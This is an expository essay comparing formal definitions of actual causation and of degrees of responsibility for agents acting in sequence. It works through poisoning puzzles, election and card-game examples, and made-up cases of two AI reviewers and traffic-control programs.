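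In the obliging assassin example, changing only the antidote or only the poison leaves the victim alive. No smaller combination changes the outcome, so the minimality requirement doesn't exclude the antidote as a cause of the survival. Counterfactual Eligibility doesn't exclude it either, since the bodyguard acts first.

There is also a risk of removing too much. Triantafyllou and colleagues give no example of this, but one can be made from the two assassins of the previous section, who have one chance each, by letting the second man add an antidote as well. The first man poisons the water, the second follows his old policy and does nothing, and the victim dies. The second man's inaction is now a but-for cause, because an antidote would have saved the victim. The first man's poisoning is a cause only if the test freezes the second man's action, and the combination of poisoning and inaction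 contains the inaction, which is already a cause by itself. So a definition that has the property and accepts ordinary but-for causes cannot count the poisoning as a cause of the death.

This seems clearly wrong, and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition gets the case right. The property removes the poisoner, like the bodyguard, because a later agent would have made up for a change in his action and could have prevented the death alone. In a long sequence of decisions, the last agent is often in that position, so an attribution method with this property may move responsibility toward whoever acted last, even when an earlier agent did the damage.

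Triantafyllou and colleagues consider a milder repair, which they credit to a 2021 thesis by Amjad Ibrahim. This variant keeps the modified definition but accepts a contingency only if no smaller part of it would be enough for the same cause. In one of their card games, an agent opened with a 5 and its team did not win. The team would have won if the agent had opened with a 1 and its second card had stayed the same. The modified definition also accepts a witness that unnecessarily holds the third card fixed, while the variant rejects it. The variant does not change the result in the bodyguard example, where the contingency contains a single, necessary action. In simulations, the variant reduced violations of the wider property but did not eliminate them.

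### What counts as the actual situation

Halpern's idea behind freezing is that "only what happens in the actual situation should matter". The assassin did poison the wine, so on the most direct reading the test may hold that action fixed. Triantafyllou and colleagues reply that he poisoned the wine only because the antidote was in the water. He never poisoned the wine after seeing the antidote go into it. On their reading, the actual situation includes the information an agent had as well as the action it took.

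They apply this reading only to actions in the cause, since the repeated poisoning would otherwise have no cause. This leaves a gap in the argument about the bodyguard. He acts first, on the same information in every row of the table, so a restriction on causes does not exclude him. The minimality property does exclude him, but it does not refer to information. A defender of Halpern's definition can fairly ask why we may freeze the assassin's restraint in one story but not his choice of drink in the other, when he had different information in both.

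The complaint about information is stronger when an action has to take a new value. The modified definition can freeze an action only at its actual value, so such an action must join the cause, even if the agent's information has changed. In the same card game, one cause under this definition consists of agent 0's second and third cards, a 4 and a 3, with a 1 and a 2 as their replacements. If agent 0 had played the 1 second, it would have held 2, 3 and 4 in the third round instead of 1, 2 and 3.

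### Normality

Halpern's own answer to the hard cases is to add something to the equations. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) he concluded that there must be more to causality than structural equations, and supplemented them with a theory of what typically happens. Halpern and Hitchcock develop this into a ranking of possible cases, where $s \succeq s'$ means that $s$ is at least as normal as $s'$. A witness counts only if the case it describes is at least as normal as the actual one:

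$$s_{\text{witness}} \succeq s_{\text{actual}}$$

"Normal" can refer to what is statistically common, to moral and legal rules, to an institution's policies, or to how a machine is supposed to work. Some pairs of cases may not be comparable in normality. In the simple version of bogus prevention, poison and antidote are both atypical things to put in coffee. The actual case has the antidote without the poison and the witness has the poison without the antidote, so neither is at least as normal as the other. The witness therefore does not count, and the antidote is not a cause.

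The obliging assassin example needs more careful treatment. In Halpern and Hitchcock's version, two bodyguards stage a foiled attack, and the second adds poison only after the first has added the antidote. The witness has poison and no antidote. If we only count atypical ingredients, the witness is more normal than the actual case, so the antidote remains a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore rank the ways in which the poison can depend on the antidote. It is most typical for nobody to add poison under any circumstances, less typical for someone to add it only after the antidote, and least typical for someone to add it regardless. The witness requires the least typical pattern, so it is less normal than the actual case and the antidote no longer counts as a cause. The pre-empted poisoning differs because nobody poisons anyone in its witness.

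Experimental evidence supports the idea that norms affect causal judgements. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a study by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist, who later has none left to write down a message. Assistants are allowed to take pens, but professors are not. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the claim that the professor caused the problem 2.2 on average and the same claim about the assistant −1.2, although each action was a but-for cause. A later replication found a smaller difference in the same direction. These results show how people use the word "cause", but they are not quite evidence that an attribution method should follow that usage.

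People can also dispute the rankings. Some readers told Halpern and Hitchcock that poisoning a drink is typical for an assassin. The two replied that it is still morally wrong, and unusual from the victim's point of view. They don't regard such disagreements as a defect, because they think a lawyer who calls something a cause should have to defend the norms behind the claim.

In the example of the two drinks, Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that normality rules out too many causes. The assassin wants to kill and can see the antidote, so cases where both substances end up in the same drink are less normal than cases where they do not. But the victim survives only when both are in the same drink. Ranking cases this way therefore disqualifies the witness against the assassin as well as the one against the bodyguard, which leaves the death without a cause.

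A defender could choose a different ranking that puts moral norms first. A harmless poisoning might then be more normal than a lethal one, which would make the assassin's action a cause again. But the bodyguard's action would be a cause too, because his witness also has both substances in one drink. A ranking that depends only on whether the two substances are in the same drink admits both witnesses or neither. To single out the assassin, the ranking would have to depend on something else as well, such as whose action the witness changes or what the assassin could see.

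### A cause without blame

Another defence is to accept that the bodyguard's action was a cause of the death but deny that this matters, since he was not to blame for it. Halpern responds similarly to a case in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 definition, only the first company's dumping is a cause, although the second company would typically count as a contributor in law. Halpern suggests leaving this to the degree of blame, which can be above zero for the second company if it did not know how much the first would dump.

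Whether the defence works for the bodyguard depends on the measure of blame. Under one common rule, his degree of responsibility is 1/2, because one of the two actions in the cause and its contingency is his. If he knew that the assassin was watching, he would have expected the same result from either choice, and his degree of blame in Chockler and Halpern's sense would also be 1/2. The defence does work under Kleiman-Weiner and Halpern's measure of blameworthiness, which gives him a score of zero if he thought the victim would die either way.

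That protects the bodyguard from moral criticism but doesn't change his degree of responsibility. If the bodyguard were a program, an operator who used those degrees to divide a repair budget could spend half of it on a choice that made no difference.

### Later work on the definition

Recent work still uses the 2015 definition. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts it, keeping frozen events at their actual values, and lists several later refinements, including a 2025 extension to models whose equations do not fix a single outcome. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) shows how to express the definition without choosing a set of frozen facts, using David Lewis's account of "if it had been the case that" in terms of similar possible worlds. The underlying definition is equivalent to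 Halpern's in models without causal loops. The antidote case has no loops, so the new formulation would not change the result for the bodyguard.

Pearl started from the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) proves that the 2015 version of the definition is equivalent to one way of making this idea precise, and argues that the earlier versions are not. This gives the 2015 version a justification that does not depend on intuitions about examples. Beckers still prefers a rival definition with a stronger notion of sufficiency, partly because the 2015 version gives unstable results. In the story of the loaded gun, A's loading of B's gun is not a cause if B simply does not shoot. If C shoots only because B does not, the loading becomes part of a cause, even though B's gun never fires.

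Beckers also discusses an objection by Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders his men to join him in shooting someone, they obey, and any one of the shots would have been enough to kill. Without the order nobody would have fired, so the leader's action is a cause of the death. If one of the others had not fired, the victim would still have died, whichever facts are frozen. Under the 2015 definition the leader's action is therefore the only cause, a result that Rosenberg and Glymour call "morally intolerable". The but-for definition gives the same answer. Neither Counterfactual Eligibility nor Actual Cause-Witness Minimality can correct it, because both properties only remove actions from causes, and the gang members' shots were never part of one.

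## A definition of cause that meets both requirements, and its difficulties

Triantafyllou and colleagues satisfy both properties with one definition. It takes each but-for cause and divides it into a cause and a contingency, according to whether the agents involved would have had the same information. "Information-state definition" is a convenient label for it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find a smallest set of actions, with alternative values for them, such that the event does not occur. This is a but-for cause in the earlier sense.
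2. Run the model again with those alternative values and the same context. The result is the witness case.
3. For each action in the set, compare the agent's information state at that moment in the actual run and in the witness case. If the two are the same, the action goes into the cause $\vec{A}$. If they differ, it goes into the contingency $\vec{W}$.

With $C^{*}$ again standing for the model after all the interventions, the third step requires

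$$(C^{*}, \vec{u}) \models (I_{i,t} = \iota_{i,t}) \ \text{ for every } A_{i,t} \in \vec{A}, \qquad (C^{*}, \vec{u}) \models \neg(I_{i,t} = \iota_{i,t}) \ \text{ for every } A_{i,t} \in \vec{W}.$$

The left-hand condition is Counterfactual Eligibility. Actual Cause-Witness Minimality follows from the first step. If the definition also returned a cause and contingency that together made up a strictly smaller set, that set would be a but-for cause too, so the larger one would not have been a smallest set. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic restated the definition, they imposed this minimality directly on the cause and contingency together.

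The definition also yields a cause whenever the but-for test does. The agent that took the earliest action in the set has the same information in both cases, because nothing before that action has changed, so that action is part of the cause.

### The earlier cases again

In the repeated poisoning, the assassin finds clean water in the witness case, so his restraint at $t-1$ moves from the but-for cause to the contingency, leaving the first poisoning as the whole cause.

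In the case of the two drinks, the assassin's poisoning of the wine is the only but-for cause and therefore the only cause. The but-for test rules out the bodyguard before any comparison of information states.

Triantafyllou and colleagues open their paper with the story of the obliging assassin, who adds poison only when the antidote is already in the cup, to illustrate a counter-intuitive verdict. Their own definition gives the same verdict, with the antidote as the cause and the poison as the contingency. Avoiding this verdict would require a normality ranking, which they note can be added to their definition.

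The definition also inherits the problem of the poisoner and the bystander who could have added an antidote. Under this definition, the bystander's inaction is the only cause, and the poisoning of the water is not part of any cause.

Unlike the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, this one lets a contingency take values that never occurred. In the five-round card game, one witness replaces agent 1's opening 5 with a 1 and its next card, a 4, with a 3. The 3 still counts as a contingency because the agent would have chosen it from a different hand.

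### Agents that remember and agents that watch

Triantafyllou and colleagues do not draw the next two consequences, but both follow from the definition. Both rely on the fact that an action in the cause always takes a new value in the witness case. The agent has the same information there and the chance terms are the same, so without an intervention the policy would produce the action the agent actually took. An intervention that set the action to that value would have no effect, and a smallest set contains no such interventions.

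Suppose first that every agent remembers its own actions. If one of an agent's actions is in the cause, that action takes a new value in the witness case, and the agent remembers the new value from then on. Its information state then differs at every later step, so none of its later actions can be in the same cause. Each agent therefore contributes at most one action to any cause.

The card game illustrates this, because a player's hand is a partial record of the cards that player has played. In the five-round example, five of the twelve but-for causes contain two cards played by the same agent. The information-state definition gives nine distinct causes for the same game, none of which contains two cards played by the same agent.

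Suppose that every agent also sees everything the others did at earlier steps. The actions at the earliest changed step then form the cause and take new values. Everyone who acts later sees the difference, so all later actions in the set become contingencies. If the agents take turns, every cause is therefore a single action by one agent.

When several agents would all have had to act differently to change the outcome, the definition under full visibility includes the first of them in the cause and excuses the others. Minimality can have the opposite effect, moving responsibility toward whoever acted last. Agents built on language models have nearly full visibility when they write to a shared transcript.

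### Two reviewers

A made-up case, not one from Triantafyllou and colleagues, shows how much can depend on visibility. Two programs review a software change, one after the other. The change goes through unless both reject it. The second reviewer approves everything. The change is bad, but both reviewers approve it.

Neither reviewer could have blocked the change alone, so the but-for cause is the pair of approvals. In the witness case, both reviewers reject. If the second reviewer sees the first vote, its information state changes from "approved" to "rejected", so its approval becomes a contingency and the first reviewer's approval is the entire cause. If the first vote is hidden, neither reviewer's information state changes, and both approvals are part of the cause.

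| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Information-state definition, first vote visible | 1/2 | 0 |
| Information-state definition, first vote hidden | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl definition, either way | 1/2 | 1/2 |

By the common rule, each agent's degree of responsibility is the number of its actions in the cause divided by the combined size of the cause and the contingency. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the pair is the cause in both versions, because holding either approval fixed at its actual value guarantees that the change goes through.

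The second reviewer's degree of zero is hard to defend. That reviewer ignored the vote it could see, so seeing it made no difference to what happened. The first reviewer's degree does not rise to make up for the missing half, but an operator who divides a repair budget in proportion to the degrees will still give all of it to the first reviewer. Once repaired, the first reviewer may reject the next bad change, but the second will still let it through.

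The contingency also plays a different role here than in the poisoning. The assassin's second action was harmless, and the test held it at its actual value to rule out a poisoning that never took place. The second reviewer's approval was one of the two votes that carried the change, and the test had to reverse it, so it is much less natural to treat that approval as a mere condition of the test.

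### What an information state should contain

One can reply here, as before, that an information state should contain only what the policy depends on. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe information states as encoding the information that an agent "uses in its decision making", and the second reviewer doesn't use the first vote. If the modeller leaves that vote out, the reviewer's information state is the same in both cases, the cause includes both approvals, and each reviewer gets 1/2.

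This can be turned into a rule. Merge two information states $\iota$ and $\iota'$ whenever the policy treats them alike, that is, whenever

$$\pi_i(a \mid \iota) = \pi_i(a \mid \iota') \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The rule works for a reviewer that approves everything, but it is fragile. Suppose the second reviewer approves with probability 0.99 after an approval and 0.98 after a rejection. The two states are no longer equivalent, so the modeller cannot merge them. In a run where the reviewer would have approved either way, this difference of one percentage point reduces the reviewer's degree of responsibility from 1/2 to 0.

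The definition also has a difficulty with memory. Suppose the second reviewer ignores the first vote when casting its own, but must afterwards write a note recording both votes. The model computes each information state from the previous one, so the reviewer's state must already contain the first vote when it casts its own. The later note therefore makes the reviewer's information state differ in the witness case, which removes its approval from the cause.

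An investigator could avoid both problems by comparing actions instead of information, asking whether the agent would have acted as it did if the test had left it alone. The second reviewer would have approved, so its approval stays in the cause. The assassin's restraint stays in the contingency because he would have poisoned the clean water.

This repair gives up Counterfactual Eligibility as Triantafyllou and colleagues state it, and brings the definition closer to the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. When an action has only two possible values, an intervention in a smallest set always sets it to the value that the policy would not have produced. The intervention gives the action a new value if the policy would have repeated the actual one, and holds it at its actual value if the policy would have switched. Sorting by behaviour therefore puts new values in the cause and frozen ones in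 the contingency, as the modified Halpern–Pearl definition does. The two definitions then differ only in the wider minimality requirement.

If one keeps the published definition and relies on the modeller to choose good information states, the modeller decides who is responsible. The company that built the second reviewer can point out that the first vote was among its program's inputs, which gives its product a degree of responsibility of 0. The company that built the first reviewer can reply that the second never used that input, which gives both products 1/2. The two models differ only in how they describe a program that always does the same thing. They assign the same probability to every sequence of votes, so testing could not tell them apart.

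### Causes as parts of sufficient sets

Other definitions do not use information states. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, which gives the NESS test its name. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) states the test using structural causal models. A set of facts is sufficient for an outcome if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the variables outside the set take. A fact is a direct NESS cause if it belongs to a sufficient set of facts that actually held, and the rest of that set is not sufficient. A fact can also be a cause indirectly, through a chain of direct causes.

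Each reviewer's approval guarantees by itself that the change goes through, so both approvals are causes, whether or not the second reviewer could see the first vote. The test also handles the case of the gang leader and his men, counting the leader and every man who fired as causes of the death.

However, the plain NESS test counts too many things as causes. In an example from Beckers, one assassin does not shoot and a second assassin kills the victim. Had the first assassin fired, his faster bullet would have made the victim collapse out of the second bullet's path. Because he did not shoot, his bullet did not hit the victim, so the second bullet did, and the victim died. Each step is a direct NESS cause of the next, so under the test the failure to shoot is a cause of the death.

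Beckers therefore uses his stricter version from *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020). It requires an alternative action that would not have been a NESS cause of the outcome along the same path of variables or any part of it. In the example, the only alternative is to shoot, and the shot would have killed the victim by a shorter path within the first, so the failure to shoot is not a cause.

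The stricter test also gives a good answer for the two drinks, if the model has only three variables: the antidote's location, the poison's location and the death. If the antidote had been in the wine instead of the water, the assassin would have poisoned the water, and the antidote's location would have led to the death along the same path. So the bodyguard's choice is not a cause of the death, but the assassin's is, because the victim would have survived if the assassin had poisoned the water.

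But this answer changes if the model becomes more detailed. If it has one variable for "the wine is deadly" and another for "the water is deadly", the antidote in the water leads to the death through the deadly wine, whereas the antidote in the wine would have led to it through the deadly water. Because the paths are different, the bodyguard's choice now counts as a cause. Beckers does not discuss the two drinks, but the result follows from his definition. Although his test no longer depends on how the modeller describes the agents' information, it now depends on how finely the modeller describes the route to the outcome.

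The sufficiency test handles the loaded-gun example better, in the variant where C shoots only because B does not. A's loading of B's gun cannot be part of any sufficient set, because such a set would require B to have fired, and B did not.

The information-state definition gives a strange result for the same story. The prisoner would have lived if A had not loaded B's gun and B had pulled the trigger, since C would then have held his fire. Neither change is enough alone, so A's loading and B's restraint together form a but-for cause. But if B knows whether his gun is loaded, changing A's action also changes B's information, and B's restraint becomes a contingency. A's loading of a gun that never fired is then a cause of the death by itself. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition at least counts the loading only together with B's restraint, because it does not allow B's pulling the trigger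 as a mere contingency.

### Where Beckers puts the agent's knowledge

For Beckers, causing an outcome is only one condition of being responsible for it. The agent must also have had an alternative that it believed, before acting, would make the outcome less likely, or would leave the outcome equally likely but make the agent less likely to be its cause. He needs the second possibility for cases such as a firing squad. If every member is certain that the others will shoot, none of them raises the probability of the death, and a condition based on that probability alone would leave nobody responsible.

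His degree of responsibility adds the two differences together:

$$d = \Delta_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha \cdot \max(0, \Delta_{\text{cause}})$$

$\Delta_{\text{outcome}}$ is how much more likely the agent thought the outcome was under its action than under the best alternative. $\Delta_{\text{cause}}$ is the corresponding difference in the probability of causing the outcome, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The best alternative is the one that makes the outcome least likely, with ties broken by the lower probability of causing it.

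Suppose the second reviewer cannot see the first vote and thinks there is a 60% chance that the first reviewer approved. By approving instead of rejecting, the second reviewer raises the probability that the change goes through from 0.6 to 1, and its own probability of being a cause from 0 to 1. Its degree is $0.4 + \alpha$. If it can see that the first reviewer approved, its own vote does not affect whether the change goes through, and its degree falls to $\alpha$.

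On this account, visibility still affects the degree, through the reviewer's beliefs, but does not change the list of causes. This seems the better way to treat it, because a reviewer that knows the decision is already settled has less at stake in its vote but has still voted for the bad change. The difficulty is that the degree depends on the agent's beliefs, which an investigator may find hard to establish for a program, and on a weight that somebody has to choose.

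### Minimal causal chains

The master's thesis *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution* (Karimian, 2025) finds causes by working backward from the outcome. It uses the situation calculus, a logic in which each situation is a history of the actions performed so far. All agents move at once at every step. The method finds the last step that turned the outcome from false to true, then replaces as many of that step's moves as it can with "wait", a move with no effects, without preventing the outcome. Next it looks for earlier moves that made the remaining ones possible or effective, and trims those steps in the same way. The result is a minimal causal chain.

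In one of Karimian's examples, Suzy needs two throws to break a bottle and Billy needs one. Suzy's second throw and Billy's only throw hit the bottle at the same time. There are two chains, one with Suzy's moves and one with Billy's. No chain contains both final throws, because either was enough to break the bottle.

Karimian defines an agent as causally responsible if it makes a move other than "wait" in a complete chain. Passive responsibility is a strategic notion, and an agent has it if it could have prevented the outcome given how the others were going to act. An agent has combined responsibility if it meets both conditions. All three notions extend to groups. For causal responsibility, and so for combined responsibility, every member must have made a move other than "wait" in the same complete chain. Passive responsibility does not require this.

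An agent can have one kind of responsibility without the others, as in this example of an attempted murder. Two killers each put half of a lethal dose into a drink. A waiter serves it at the next step, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing. If the waiter had not served the drink, one of the killers would have. The killers have all three kinds of responsibility. The waiter has only the causal kind, because he could not have prevented the attempt. The guard has only the passive kind, because on Karimian's account doing nothing is never an actual cause.

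By contrast, the information-state definition counts the guard's inaction as a cause with a degree of 1, because "do nothing" is an ordinary action in a Dec-POMDP and a different choice by the guard would have prevented the attempt. Each killer's poisoning also has a degree of 1. Serving the drink has a degree of 1/2, because it matters only if the killer who stood ready to serve is held back. An operator might well want to know about a monitoring program that failed to raise an alarm. But a single score puts that program on the same level as the poisoners, whereas Karimian's two lists keep them separate.

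The chains give a poor result for the two reviewers. The change needs only one approval, so the first reviewer's vote settles the outcome and is the only vote in the chain, whether or not the second reviewer can see it. Only the first reviewer therefore has causal responsibility. Passive responsibility belongs only to the pair, because neither reviewer could have blocked the change given the other's behaviour. Nobody has the combined kind of responsibility, because neither the first reviewer nor the pair has both.

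A chain also leaves out influence that works through other agents' decisions. The gang leader's order neither made any of the shots possible nor made any more deadly, so it is not in any chain, although his own shot is. The method covers only outcomes that were false at the start, which excludes questions about why a victim survived. Karimian also notes that it does not account for what the agents knew or how to divide responsibility within a group.

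### Verdicts by case and definition

Most of these verdicts come from applying the definitions to the cases, not from the authors' publications. "With" joins actions that form one cause, and a semicolon separates different causes. The Halpern–Pearl column uses the version that freezes only actions, and the Beckers column uses the counterfactual NESS test.

| Case | But-for | Modified Halpern–Pearl | Information-state | Beckers | Karimian |
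|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated poisoning | first poisoning with later restraint | first poisoning | first poisoning | first poisoning | first poisoning |
| Two drinks | assassin's choice | assassin's choice; bodyguard's choice | assassin's choice | assassin's choice; also the bodyguard's in a more detailed model | assassin's choice |
| Poisoner, and bystander with an antidote | bystander's inaction | poisoning; bystander's inaction | bystander's inaction | poisoning; bystander's inaction | poisoning |
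| Obliging assassin (victim survives) | antidote with poison | antidote | antidote | antidote | not covered |
| Two reviewers, first vote visible | first approval with second | first approval with second | first approval | first approval; second approval | first approval |
| Two reviewers, first vote hidden | first approval with second | first approval with second | first approval with second | first approval; second approval | first approval |
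| Loaded gun, C fires only because B does not | C's shot; A's loading with B's restraint | C's shot; A's loading with B's restraint | C's shot; A's loading, if B knows whether the gun is loaded | C's shot, and not A's loading | C's shot |
| Gang leader who gives the order and also shoots | leader's action | leader's action | leader's action | leader's action; each man's shot | each shot, but not the order |

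## From causes to degrees of responsibility

A list of causes identifies the actions behind a failure, but an operator who has to rank the agents or divide a repair budget also needs numbers. The rule used for the two reviewers derives from a formula for single events that Chockler and Halpern published in 2004.

### How close an action came to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern begin with an election. Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0, and every vote for him is a cause of his victory under the 2001 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. The same holds for his supporters if he wins 6–5, yet each of them seems more responsible for the narrow win. The degree of responsibility captures this difference:

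$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

Here $N$ is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action. In the 6–5 vote, any supporter could have reversed the result alone, so $N$ is 0 and each supporter's degree is 1. In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch to Mr G first, so each voter's degree is 1/6. After a 1001–0 vote, it would be 1/501. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

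Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". The only voter in a 1–0 election has a degree of 1, and so does each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election, although those hundred might reasonably feel that they share the responsibility.

The formula also leaves out how much each person contributed. In a case from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, one voter casts a block of eight votes and a second voter casts a smaller block for the same candidate. The first voter's degree of responsibility is 1. The second voter's is 1/2, because his block becomes decisive if the first voter splits the eight votes evenly. It would still be 1/2 if he had one vote and the first voter had a thousand.

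Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the facts to deal with such cases. Two people dump 900 and 100 pounds of garbage on a porch, which collapses. If either load would have been enough, each person's degree is 1/2, and weighting by pounds changes the degrees to 0.9 and 0.1. (In the published example the porch can bear 999 pounds. Removing either load would then have saved it, so both degrees should be 1, with or without weights, and not the 1/2 that Chockler and Halpern give.)

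### The version for agents

In a sequence of decisions, one agent may be behind several of the actions in a cause. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, extend the degree to agents. For each cause and witness, let $k$ be the number of variables in the cause and contingency together, and $m$ the number in the cause that the agent controls. The agent's degree of responsibility is the largest value of

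$$\frac{m}{k}$$

over all causes and witnesses, or 0 if the agent has no part in any cause. An agent that neglected a larger proportion of the tasks behind a failure therefore has a higher degree. Alechina and colleagues want to use these numbers to decide whom to sanction, whom to trust with the next plan, and whose failures to investigate first.

Their example is a road upgrade. One contractor has to do a preparatory task, a second contractor then has to lay cables, and the first then has to surface the road. None of the three tasks gets done. If the second contractor was willing to lay the cables, the cause of the failure is the first contractor's two omissions, and the degrees of responsibility are 1 for the first contractor and 0 for the second. If the second contractor was also unwilling, the cause consists of all three omissions, and the degrees are 2/3 and 1/3.

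Nobody can observe which of these is true, because the second contractor never had the chance to start. Alechina and colleagues handle this uncertainty with Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, and suggest presuming that agents were willing unless there is evidence otherwise. The second contractor's 1/3 depends on a modelling choice. Its unwillingness had no effect on the road, but it counts because the model has a separate variable for each agent's intention to do a task, whereas a trajectory in a Dec-POMDP contains only states and actions.

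### A lower degree for a worse policy

The 2004 formula counts only the facts that have to change. The version for agents also counts the facts that the test holds at their actual values. In the model of Suzy and Billy that includes whether each rock hits or misses, Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1 under the 2004 formula, because the test leaves Billy's miss as it was. The degree is 1/2 if that miss counts towards $k$.

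Counting frozen facts is defensible, since keeping Billy's rock from hitting when it otherwise would have is also an interference. But counting them has an awkward consequence for agents, which Triantafyllou and colleagues point out with the repeated poisoning.

The assassin poisons the water at his first chance and leaves it alone at his second. Suppose his policy was never to poison at the second chance. Changing only his first action then saves the victim, so the contingency is empty and his degree of responsibility is 1. Now suppose his policy was to poison the water whenever he found it clean. Saving the victim then also requires fixing his second action so that he doesn't poison the water, which raises $k$ to 2 and lowers his degree to 1/2. The assassin who was more determined to kill therefore has half the other's degree of responsibility, although both acted the same way.

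| Rule | Would poison only once | Would poison again if the water was clean |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 formula, applied to the first poisoning | 1 | 1 |
| Version for agents, with but-for causes | 1 | 1 |
| Version for agents, with the modified Halpern–Pearl or information-state definition | 1 | 1/2 |

In the second row, the but-for cause contains both of the more determined assassin's actions, so his share is two out of two. Moving his restraint to the contingency corrects the cause but lowers his degree of responsibility. An attribution method that adopts Counterfactual Eligibility must therefore also change the $m/k$ rule, or it will reward an agent for being ready to err again.

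This matters more for programs than for assassins, because a developer who knew the rule could lower a program's degree of responsibility by giving it a policy that repeats its mistakes whenever something corrects them.

### Membership in several causes

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, raise a different objection. The rule uses only the cause in which an agent has its largest share, so it ignores how many causes the agent belongs to.

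In their example, the bad outcome is that two coins show different sides. Player 1 chooses between two modes. In the first, players 2 and 3 each pick a side without seeing the other's choice. In the second, a random toss replaces player 2's choice, and player 3 sees the result before picking a side. Players 2 and 3 can prevent a mismatch if they agree on a side for the first mode and player 3 copies the toss in the second. Players 1 and 3 can also prevent it if player 1 chooses the second mode and player 3 copies the toss. No player can guarantee a match alone.

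The smallest groups with the power to prevent the outcome are therefore {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Extending the Chockler–Halpern degree to these groups gives every player a degree of 1/2, although player 3 is indispensable and players 1 and 2 are interchangeable.

Baier and colleagues instead use the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result in game theory. Suppose the players join a group one at a time. A player's share of responsibility is the proportion of all possible orders in which that player's arrival first gives the group the power to prevent the outcome. Of the six orders here, player 3 is decisive in the four where it does not come first, so its share is 2/3. Players 1 and 2 are decisive in one order each, so each has a share of 1/6.

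This example concerns what the players could have prevented before the game began, but the objection applies equally to a completed run. If every way to avoid a failure involves changing a particular agent's action, that agent had more power over the result than an agent whose action changes in only one of those ways.

### A weighted average over all causes

Triantafyllou and colleagues respond to both objections with a family of methods. List every pair of a cause and a witness that the chosen definition returns, number the pairs $c = 1, 2, \dots$, and give each a weight $b_c$ that is not negative. At least one weight must be positive. Agent $i$'s degree of responsibility is

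$$\frac{\sum_c b_c \cdot \dfrac{m_c}{k_c}}{\sum_c b_c}, \qquad k_c = |\vec{A}| + |\vec{W}| - w_c,$$

where $m_c$ is the number of the agent's actions in the cause and $w_c$ the number of its actions in the contingency. The weights may differ from agent to agent. An agent that appears in no cause has a degree of 0.

The average includes pairs that do not involve the agent, which contribute zero, so an agent that belongs to more of the causes gets a higher degree of responsibility. For example, if one cause involves agents 1 and 3, another involves agents 2 and 3, and the two are weighted equally, agent 3 would have a degree of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each.

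Subtracting $w_c$ gives the assassin who would have poisoned the water again the same degree of responsibility as the one who would have poisoned it only once. The first has one action in the cause and one in the contingency, so $k_c = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ and his degree is 1. The second also has a degree of 1, because his contingency is empty. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot reduce its responsibility by adopting a policy that would make more mistakes in the counterfactual case. They compare this to performance monotonicity, a property they had earlier proposed for blame scores.

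The subtraction achieves this for any single pair of cause and witness, but the average can undo it. In a case that Triantafyllou and colleagues do not consider, there is also a guard who can lock the dining room between the assassin's first and second chances, without knowing whether the water contains poison. In the actual run, the guard leaves the room unlocked. If the assassin would have poisoned the water only once, his first action is the only cause and his degree of responsibility is 1.

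If the assassin would have poisoned the water again, the victim can be saved in two ways. In both, the assassin leaves the water clean the first time. Then either he holds back at his second chance or the guard locks him out. The information-state definition therefore gives two causes: the first poisoning alone, with the assassin's restraint as the contingency, and the first poisoning together with the unlocked door. The assassin's ratios are 1 and 1/2, so with equal weights his degree is 3/4. The guard's degree is 1/4, for failing to prevent a second poisoning that never happened. The assassin's readiness to kill again has again reduced his degree, though by less than before.

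The subtraction also covers only the agent's own actions. In the variant with two assassins who have one chance each, the second man's restraint is the contingency for the first man's poisoning, so the first man has a degree of 1/2 even under the new rule, whereas a single assassin with both chances has a degree of 1. A developer could exploit this by splitting one program into two agents that together behave as the original did.

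The degree of responsibility is meant to be lower when another agent stood ready to bring about the same outcome. This is reasonable when the two agents are unrelated, but makes little sense when they are parts of the same product. An investigator can correct for this by counting agents under common control as one, which requires knowing who controls them.

### Four ways of choosing the weights

Triantafyllou and colleagues describe four particular methods, which differ in what they count separately:

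- **AC** ("actual causes") gives every distinct cause the same weight. If a cause has several witnesses, the method uses the one with the highest ratio for the agent in question.
- **ACCS** ("counterfactual settings") gives the same weight to every distinct combination of a cause and a set of alternative actions that would have avoided the outcome. It again uses the contingency with the highest ratio.
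- **ACW** ("witnesses") gives every pair of cause and witness the same weight, so different contingencies count separately too.
- **ACW-I** ("improvement") weights every pair by how much better the result would have been.

A made-up traffic case shows how the results can differ. An upstream program releases a column of cars, although it could have held or diverted them. In either case its own policy would have sent the cars on shortly afterwards, so the test must also change its later action, either to letting the cars through slowly ("meter") or to stopping them ("stop"). A downstream program keeps the standard timing, and extending the green light would have been enough alone. Suppose that the information-state definition returns these four pairs:

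| Cause | Alternative | Contingency | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| upstream program's release | hold | its later action set to "meter" | 1 |
| upstream program's release | divert | its later action set to "meter" | 1 |
| upstream program's release | divert | its later action set to "stop" | 1 |
| downstream program's standard timing | extend | none | 3 |

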